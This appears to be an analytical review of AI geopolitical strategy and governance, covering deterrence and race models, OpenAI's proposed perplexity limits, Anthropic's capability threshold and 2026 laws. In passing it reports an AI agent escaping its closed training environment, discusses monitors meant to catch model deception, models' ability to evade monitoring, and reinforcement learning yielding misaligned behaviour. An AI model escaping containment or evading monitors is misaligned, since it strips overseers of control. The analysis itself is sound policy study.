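Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two RAND strategists, one of whom co-authored the critique, propose to reduce what a rival could gain by attacking or getting ahead. Their goal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* is to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI while keeping as many long-term options open as possible. They would make the American AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

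The strategy is based on the claim that a rival has less reason to start a war if it can't expect to knock out American AI or win quickly with a new weapon. This idea comes from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy fails if one side can gain a lead so sudden and large that no preparation would let the other survive it.

Rideout has a practical advantage over MAIM because the United States could begin without China's agreement and without knowing how far China has progressed. Its weakness is that it mainly addresses conflict between states. Spare data centres would help a country recover from an attack, but would do little about a misaligned system that the country's own companies had built and were running in all of those centres.

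Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, also centres on resilience. He adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence about those projects, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to be much stronger in some fields than others. He also expects that even very capable AI would need time to turn discoveries into factories and weapons, so no single moment would bring total dominance.

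Uneven progress across fields would weaken the case for preventive attack, but it doesn't rule out a decisive lead, because an advantage in one critical field might be enough. Mahmood reports that AI systems have already found thousands of flaws in supposedly secure software, and an attacker who could use such flaws against a rival's military communications would not need to be ahead in biology. Mazarr concedes that leaders might act dangerously if they expected a sudden shift of power, whether or not they were right.

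His means also conflict. He recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI system so that a surprise attack can't destroy it. If China did the same, American intelligence would find it harder to see what China was building, and the secrecy could create the suspicion that his promises are supposed to reduce. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend the opposite, keeping AI projects and their data centres visible and vulnerable.

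### Restraint abroad and investment at home

In the CSIS essay, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen apply restraint, an older American grand strategy, to AI. Supporters of restraint think geography and nuclear weapons already make the United States very secure, so it should avoid most foreign wars and rely on diplomacy and trade. Lonergan and Jensen want to preserve American security and prosperity by investing in data, computing power and energy at home. Abroad, they would replace some traditional alliances with looser economic partnerships that secure supplies of chips and minerals.

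They argue that AI will matter most through the economy, so a country that spends less on distant wars and more on its own industry will end up stronger. Drones might also replace some soldiers and allow a smaller defence budget. The strategy depends on the premise that Chinese progress in AI doesn't threaten the American homeland. If AI could neutralise nuclear deterrence, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, the United States would have to worry about who leads in AI.

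CSIS supports the economic argument with figures on corporate spending. In 2025 Amazon invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure, $20 billion more than the year before, while Google invested $85 billion and Meta $72 billion. Together the three companies invested $257 billion that year, far more than most countries spend on national security. Meta planned to spend $600 billion over the following three years. Lonergan and Jensen also point out that Nvidia's market value of $5 trillion exceeds the size of the German economy, but this compares a company's price with a country's annual output, so it is weak evidence of which is more powerful.

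The spending figures are better evidence of who holds the means than of whether restraint is correct. A president can order an aircraft carrier to move, but cannot simply order Amazon to build a data centre in a particular country. Lonergan and Jensen expect companies to press for deregulation and for access to foreign markets and talent, which may conflict with a government's wish to produce more at home. Reliance on foreign supplies also limits the government, since China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium and processes 90 percent of its rare earth minerals, which chipmakers and other manufacturers need. Lonergan and Jensen therefore prefer keeping trade open to fighting with export restrictions.

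The essay approves of the Trump administration's deregulation and its support for data centres, but argues that the administration's overseas military operations and its restrictions on trade, immigration and research undermine American AI. The essay doesn't resolve a problem with its own strategy. Although restraint in foreign policy may reassure China, a rapid build-up of AI at home may alarm it, because Chinese planners cannot be sure what the computing power is for. The essay also cites Stuart Russell's warning about AI systems that don't follow human preferences, but its strategy gives companies more freedom without explaining who would make them careful.

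### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans favour a government-led race. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the premises behind such a race also imply that it would be self-defeating. They accept those premises only for the sake of argument.

One premise is that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The superintelligence would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, and its capabilities would have to grow very quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The other premise is that states are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence could do.

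If both are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, a racing state faces three dangers:

- **War.** Its rivals will see the project as a threat to their existence and may attack before it succeeds. The state could avoid this only if rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could hide an enormous project, or if rivals thought they might win the race themselves.
- **Loss of control.** A system strong enough to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be strong enough to threaten its makers, and racing leaves them less time to make it safe.
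- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over people at home as over enemies abroad, so an American victory could end American democracy.

A state must avoid all three dangers to win in any useful sense. If it had an 80 percent chance of avoiding each one, independently of the others, it would have a 51 percent chance of avoiding them all. Katzke and Futerman give no such figures and take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

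Katzke and Futerman's argument is effective against anyone who says that superintelligence would be both all-powerful and easy to control, but it doesn't show that racing is the worse choice. A government might accept a 49 percent chance of disaster if it were certain that a hostile rival would otherwise win. Katzke and Futerman therefore need a workable alternative, and they propose that both sides agree not to build superintelligence and allow inspections to check compliance. They think states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only because they expected others to, so reliable inspection could stop the race.

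This plan depends most on inspectors being able to recognise a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the ordinary economy. That seems doubtful when private companies are doing the work and financing it with commercial products. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that most leading AI companies are planning for AI systems that do AI research. The forbidden project might run on the same chips as a profitable business.

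### What the games show

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses game theory to work out when two rival countries would choose restraint. In its model, each country chooses a cautious or an accelerated pace, and AGI arrives either way. The country that gets it first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, *c*. A country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first.

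When its rival is cautious, a country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating and loses *c*. The table shows one country's average result, using invented numbers. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, this gain is 20.

| Shared harm (*c*) | Rival's choice | Result if cautious | Result if accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cautious | 60 | 70 |
| 10 | Accelerates | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | Cautious | 60 | 50 |
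| 30 | Accelerates | 10 | 30 |

When the harm is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both end up with 50, although both could have had 60 by being cautious. When the harm is 30, each country does best by matching its rival, so it should choose caution only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also be cautious is more than two in three.

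If a country is sure its rival will accelerate, the harm from a hurried AI project doesn't affect its own decision, because it will suffer that harm in any case. This helps explain what the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is unsafe but are even more afraid of the other side getting it first. The result depends partly on Abraham and colleagues' simplifying assumption that two hurried projects are no more dangerous than one. If the second adds to the danger, even a government that is sure its rival will accelerate has some reason to hold back.

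Restraint can be easier when countries choose repeatedly, because each can punish cheating by accelerating later. This doesn't work if everyone knows which round is the last, since nobody can punish cheating in that round, and the same reasoning then undermines restraint in the round before it. It can work if the end is uncertain. But the arrival of AGI ends the game, so a country that cheats and reaches AGI first escapes punishment.

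With a harm of 10, this depends heavily on how quickly cheating is detected. Assuming that neither country gains anything before AGI arrives, a country that cheats gets 70 if AGI arrives before its rival notices the cheating, and 50 if the rival notices first and accelerates too. Keeping the agreement gives it 60, so cheating is the better choice only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the rival notices. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each month, inspectors must be able to detect cheating within six months to deter it.

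In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. In his one-shot game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes and the arrival of "wonder weapons" all make the rivalry worse in his models. One possible reason for the difference is that a wonder weapon might take away a country's power to punish cheating. Root finds conditions for cooperation only when he adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and misalignment. Even then, the cooperation he describes is about preventing the spread of the technology.

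In both sets of models, a large enough shared danger can lead rivals to show restraint. Nobody has measured that danger or the value of being first, so officials can't use the models to determine which game they are in. Abraham and colleagues also assume that governments set the pace for their companies and that both countries see the same risks.

### What officials chose in an exercise

RAND has also asked people to make such choices under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants advised an imaginary American president, with someone playing the national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI, and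 asked for government support.

Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give companies access to sensitive or classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims for itself, since neither China's timetable nor the company's announcement was obviously true. Those most worried about falling behind China favoured speeding up American work or hindering Chinese work, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and would have bypassed normal government procedures to act quickly.

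Girven, a RAND researcher, describes the goal of such exercises as preparedness, not prediction. They can reveal what information officials would ask for and which procedures would be too slow, but not whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. A scenario that begins with a Chinese crash programme may also encourage participants to think in terms of a race, and participants did not have to live with the results of their decisions. The most useful finding is that participants' beliefs about first-mover advantage, which they could not check, affected how much risk of conflict they would accept.

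### Shared and disputed premises

All these writers think that fear of a rival's AI could cause a war or make developers careless, even if the rival intends neither. Nearly all focus on the United States and China. They also agree that each government needs to know more about the other's work, but disagree about whether a government should reveal its own. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks for an arrangement that "maintains enough stability among competing actors" to develop AI well, which most of the other writers could accept. The habit of treating states as the only players is less convincing, given the spending figures in the CSIS essay.

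The sharpest dispute is over whether the first state to develop advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage. The case for MAIM depends on this being at least possible, and Katzke and Futerman assume it in their argument against racing. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a marathon in which countries gain by spreading AI through their economies. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks a resilient country could fall behind early and still pull ahead later. Both papers may be right about economic power even if a single new weapon could give one state a decisive military advantage, so evidence about productivity won't settle the military question.

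A state most needs to see what its rivals are doing when its strategy depends on responding to them. MAIM and a verified agreement both fail if a state can hide its work, although an agreement could give inspectors access that spies lack. Rideout requires less information about rivals because resilience is useful against many kinds of attack.

MAIM's usefulness depends on how fast AI progresses, which is disputed. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the two critics point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. David Abecassis objects that intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. But if it takes years, a rival that is only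 months behind may catch up, leaving no monopoly to prevent. MAIM is most useful if progress is fast enough for the leader to pull decisively ahead but slow enough for rivals to intervene first, and nobody has shown that the real pace will fall in that range.

Loss of control offers the best basis for agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja, Katzke and Futerman, and Abraham and colleagues all treat it as a shared danger, though Abraham and colleagues note that one country might be better than another at shifting the harm elsewhere. Lonergan and Jensen make little use of it, and participants in Two Moonshots disagreed about how much weight it deserved. In the example where accelerating brings a gain of 20, two governments would no longer face a prisoner's dilemma if both came to believe that the shared harm was 30 rather than 10. Even then, each would need good reason to expect the other to hold back.

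## Joining technical research, policy and institutions

Even if the American and Chinese governments both wanted to refrain from building superintelligence, they could not do it alone. Engineers would have to distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones, legislators would have to pass laws that bind the companies building these systems, and someone would have to check compliance. Different people do these jobs, at different speeds, and each job depends on the others.

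### Four links in a chain

A rule that limits a dangerous technology needs a measurement, a threshold, a duty to act, and a body that can check compliance and enforce the rule. With a speed limit, a radar gun measures speed, a sign gives the threshold, the law requires drivers to stay below it, and the police can stop those who don't. For AI, different people control different parts of such a rule.

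| Link | What it needs | Who controls it now |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A test that tracks danger | Mostly developers, who own the models and decide which outsiders may examine them |
| Threshold | A result that calls for action | Mostly developers, in safety policies they write themselves |
| Duty to act | A rule about what happens next | Developers for their own promises, legislatures for anything binding |
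| Enforcement | Access to check, and power to punish | Governments, which often lack the access |

Technical research supplies the measurement, but it can't set the threshold, because that depends on how much risk people will accept in return for the benefits of AI. Policy is also limited by the quality of the research, and institutions are limited by the policy they have to apply. Legislators can't write a workable duty around a test if two competent auditors would get different results from it, and inspectors can't enforce a limit that nobody has set.

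A single strategy could therefore join the three kinds of work if it specified all four links and named someone responsible for each. OpenAI proposed a strategy of this kind in November 2026 but left several of the links unresolved.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out their two principles, which are that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer should have to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit.

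This was a change of position. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever judged that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and would need something like global surveillance. The new proposal doesn't rule superintelligence out either, but would make developers wait at each step.

The yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed comparing developers' models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage that was not in its training data. Before each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to everything that might come next. If the tokens that did come next had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, the model's log-perplexity is

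−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and its perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, and a limit on capability would be a score that no developer's model may go below.

Pachocki argues for this measure on the grounds that models gain surprising new abilities mainly by getting better at prediction. Perplexity might therefore give warning of a new ability even if nobody knows what it will be, whereas ordinary tests only detect abilities that somebody thought to test for. Developers can also track perplexity during training, so they could stop before reaching a limit.

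Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power, the measure used in many earlier proposals. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, and a limit on computing power would miss those gains. A staff member at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made this point in a personal comment quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

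But the score has no clear connection to human ability, the standard OpenAI wants to use for limiting AI. Language models already predict text better than people do, so a human score can't mark the point where superintelligence begins. Nobody knows which abilities emerge at which score either. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

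That range is very narrow. If the logarithm is the natural one, crossing it raises the typical probability a model gives the right token from 49.7 to 50.7 percent. Models may also cross it quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the scores OpenAI published for 13 models it had tested on text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing the range would take eleven months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one, less time than most governments need to hold a consultation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Thezvi doubts that this explains the acceleration.

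### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls the measure an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A perplexity limit covers only the first of two stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss (another name for log-perplexity), but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but scores 137 against o3's 149. A perplexity limit would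 therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

These scores come from one company's private assessment of a competitor's models, but OpenAI's own data support the same conclusion. According to thezvi, the data show little difference between the first-stage training of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved between the two releases.

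Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much such a limit would slow progress. It compares the scores of models that anyone can download on an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as among the best models (52 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75). If that applied to the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a strict limit. The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies that could not improve the first stage would put more money into the second.

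Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could cheat with very little effort, by changing its training so that the score gets worse while the model stays as capable. Examiners know how to look for the usual kind of cheating, where people try to look better than they are, but here the developer would want to look worse. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could easily manipulate it for a particular set of test data.

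The last objection is that a limit on the first stage would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection is the most serious of the three, because a safety rule that shifted effort towards the riskier method might do more harm than no rule.

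Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company tests on its own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves but not their heights. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 840. If one splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, and the second model looks far more capable. Engineers can fix these problems by dividing total loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same passages. OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that the adjustment was easy, and they seem to be right, but the companies would still have to agree on who chooses the passages and keeps them secret.

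Besides perplexity, Kaplan wants to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to manipulate all of these at once. They also measure the danger more directly than perplexity does, but less precisely.

### When a developer could go further

OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be. Altman and Brockman say it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki wants developers to wait at the limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. Today's monitors check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of deception or cheating.

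The proposal depends most on technical research here, because only researchers can provide the evidence for going past the limit that policymakers set. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a limit applied honestly would become an indefinite moratorium. The companies would then be under pressure to accept a weaker milestone, and under the present proposal they would also judge whether they had reached it. Inventing a new monitor is a poor milestone in any case. A better one would specify how often the monitor must catch a model that testers had trained to deceive it.

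Stein-Perlman also objects to limiting models themselves. He argues that companies held at a limit would keep discovering better training methods, so they could advance suddenly when it was lifted, and a country that stole those methods could make the same advance sooner. He would rather limit computing power or require delays before companies deploy new models.

### A promise that competitors may not be allowed to make

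The duty to act would be voluntary, at least at first. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared because cautious developers would otherwise fall behind. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. To a customer, rival companies' promise not to improve their products beyond a certain point looks much like a promise not to compete. On 18 September 2026, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reports, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), that the plaintiffs treat public support for slower development from the companies' leaders as evidence of an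 illegal agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

The plaintiffs were suing over speeches. A written limit with a number in it would be much easier to present as an agreement, so developers that adopted one together would risk losing in court. That may be why Kaplan describes the plan as one that companies could adopt "individually". A company that limits itself without consulting its rivals has made no agreement with them, but it risks falling behind them, which OpenAI wants to avoid.

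The government could solve this problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Congress could require the limit or exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed it, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with modest steps such as sharing test methods. It probably wouldn't protect a joint decision to withhold better products, so a strict limit needs legislation.

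### Nobody to check

The proposal doesn't say who would check that companies obey, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI's leaders have previously suggested who could oversee companies. In 2023 they wanted an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that voluntary safety commitments should become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

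Within one country, checking perplexity would be fairly simple. An auditor with access to the model from before reinforcement learning could run it on secret test passages. It would be harder to confirm that the company had handed over the right model and had no better one elsewhere. Across borders, inspectors would also face the long-standing problem of seeing enough to be sure without learning secrets. Chinese developers have no part in the proposal so far.

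Measurement is the most developed link, although it does not cover reinforcement learning and needs common units. The threshold has no number, and there is no reliable way to show that crossing one would be safe. The duty is only an invitation, and competitors who accept it together may break the law. There is no enforcement. The proposal was only a starting point and prompted Anthropic to publish data that developers rarely share, so it would be unfair to call it a failure after a week. But the work it leaves undone is mainly political and legal, and better measurement will not complete it.

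### A company that reached its own threshold

A few weeks earlier, a different chain had been tested at Anthropic, whose safety policy includes a threshold for progress accelerated by AI. The company reaches the threshold if it either observes such a speed-up or expects one.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

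On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended filing for the sale of its shares that it had met the threshold. It said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's assessment may have influenced the announcement, but the order of events doesn't prove that it did.

The first two links worked better here than in OpenAI's proposal. An outsider did the measuring, the threshold existed beforehand, and the company said publicly that it had reached that threshold. Letting expectations count was sensible, because a company that waited for proof might act too late, but it also gives managers more discretion over when the threshold applies.

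The other two links were weaker. Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it. It also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it means readers can't check the most important part of the assessment. A government inspector with a duty of secrecy could have seen the evidence without publishing it. Securities law came closest to outside enforcement, because it penalises companies for misleading investors. It gives Anthropic a strong reason to tell the truth about having met the threshold, but doesn't require it to slow down.

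### Laws, orders and declarations in 2026

American states and the federal government, along with several foreign governments, have begun to build parts of the chain.

| Measure | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
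| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, and yearly independent audits from 2028 | Binding from January 2027 |
| Federal release framework | Government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards | Voluntary |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | Voluntary |

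The state laws are the firmest. California's also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company's promises become legal duties, although the company still decides what to promise. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. For any company the law covers, that is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the fine alone will not deter a company that expects to gain a lead by cutting corners. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

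At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for the voluntary release framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

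The June order shows that the federal government can stop a company from offering a model within days. That power is the fourth link, but there is no published threshold for using it. Developers can't tell in advance which results would lead to another order, so they can't design their models or safeguards to avoid one. Nor can outsiders tell whether officials acted because of danger or for some other reason. Withdrawing a model from customers also doesn't stop its developer from using it internally, where an AI system that does AI research may pose the greater risk.

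President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord at the end of September (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making the accord binding. Altman has presented perplexity as a way to carry out the accord's promise of common standards. If the government adopted his suggestion, the duty would come from a public authority, which would largely remove the antitrust problem.

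Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

In Silove's terms, these measures are not a plan, because no document ranks their ends or explains how they fit together. The state laws show some sign of a principle, since they are all based on the idea that developers should disclose how they manage risk and report what goes wrong. The federal government declared a different principle, cooperation without regulation, but broke it within weeks of the June order. It is too early to identify a lasting pattern, because most of the measures date from 2026 and two of the state laws have not yet taken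 effect.

None of the measures limits how capable a model may be. The bodies with power over developers have set no capability thresholds, and the developers that have written their own are accountable mainly to themselves. A law could combine that power with the developers' thresholds without any new theory. It could require a developer that reaches a threshold in its published framework to stop until an independent auditor confirms that the promised safeguards work. The law would also have to prevent developers from removing their thresholds to avoid this requirement.

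### Whether national strategies match aims to instruments

The same gap between aims and means appears in other countries. More than 60 had published national AI strategies by 2025, according to *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025). The paper compares strategies from an OECD database, chosen to cover different regions, levels of development and traditions of government. It maps each strategy's objectives, foresight methods and policy instruments, and uses matrices and network analysis to find which are connected. Such matrices can show which objectives have no policy instrument to support them.

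The most coherent strategies closely linked economic competitiveness to innovation funding. A common weakness was that governments declared ethical aims without regulation to match. One likely reason is that a finance ministry can fund research as soon as it has the money, whereas a regulator must first define what it will measure and forbid. Azin and Zandhessami also cite earlier research in which foresight exercises influenced research priorities in several European countries but had little effect on regulation.

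The study deserves only modest weight. Its sample is given as "15-20" strategies, and another researcher can't repeat the analysis without an exact number. It also compares documents, and a government may do more or less than it promises in them.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a larger study led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, assesses what governments have set up in 24 countries. Its contributors include universities, research institutes and many technology companies. The study uses public information up to 31 August 2026 and 22 indicators in six dimensions. Most countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety and evaluation, in verification and compliance, and in accountability.

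For several indicators, fewer than 30 percent of the countries (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements. These indicators included the reporting of incidents and near misses, and the ability to restrict what an AI system may do once it is in use. Governments seem to have found it easier to create an office than to give it reliable measurements and the power to act on them.

The assessment records whether arrangements exist, so it can't show whether they work, and a country that keeps its preparations secret will look unprepared. It leaves out military AI, and Qiao and colleagues warn against treating the sample as a ranking. Even so, the two studies found similar weaknesses using different methods, so it is less likely that either result is due only to the method used.

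### Coordination without a master plan

Perhaps no single strategy should try to coordinate research, policy and institutions. Many actors can adjust to one another without one, and some already do. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on 22 November, thezvi called on Anthropic to follow, and Kaplan published Anthropic's twelve days after Pachocki's article. No contract or regulator required it. Developers can also comply with different state laws without a single strategy. A developer that sets up a system to report incidents to New York within 72 hours can use it to meet California's 15-day deadline.

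The best argument for this approach is that a mistake in a shared plan affects everyone who follows it. If Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning, a universal perplexity limit would push every leading developer towards the riskier method at once. If each developer or government used a different measure, a bad measure would do less damage, and the other developers and governments could learn from it.

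Resilience follows the same logic. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer whether a criminal, a foreign army or a misaligned system attacks them, and nobody has to predict which. Jackson, whose RAND paper compares AI competition to a pentathlon, thinks a resilient country can recover from an early setback. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan apply the idea to society in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risk and also want institutional reform.

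METR's findings don't refute this position. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. If they are right about the pace, institutions will have time to learn from moderate failures. Even if they are wrong, resilience will still help against misuse and accidents, but it can't reverse a permanent loss of human control.

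### Gaps between actors

The argument against relying on separate efforts is that each actor may look after only its own part, leaving nobody responsible for how the parts connect. For example, one company builds a model, another gives it tools and passwords, and a third uses it to run a warehouse or a bank. Each may test its own part carefully without anyone testing the combination. Qiao and colleagues argue that risks increasingly arise across tools, organisations and borders, where they can build up and amplify one another. They rate the arrangements for sharing information about incidents and exchanging warnings across borders among the weakest they assessed.

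This argument is strong, but it supports better connections more than it supports a master plan. Qiao and colleagues recommend comparable evaluations, joint verification, shared incident reports and clear divisions of responsibility, none of which requires a central authority. Under their proposal, a country could also protect its users from weaknesses discovered in another country.

Connecting research, policy and institutions is not enough to manage some dangers, because the least careful actor largely determines the result. If one company finds a good defence against a cyberattack, others can copy it, but nine companies' refusal to build an uncontrollable system does not stop a tenth from building it. Suppose nine developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a tenth has a 20 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about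 27 percent. Eliminating the risk from the nine careful developers would reduce the total only to 20 percent, while a rule that made the tenth as careful as the others would reduce it to under 10 percent.

Voluntary promises tend to attract developers that were already fairly careful, so they may miss the developer that matters most. For dangers of this kind, a binding threshold that covers every capable developer is very valuable, even if everything else remains decentralised. It would also be the hardest part to achieve, because it has to include developers in rival countries.

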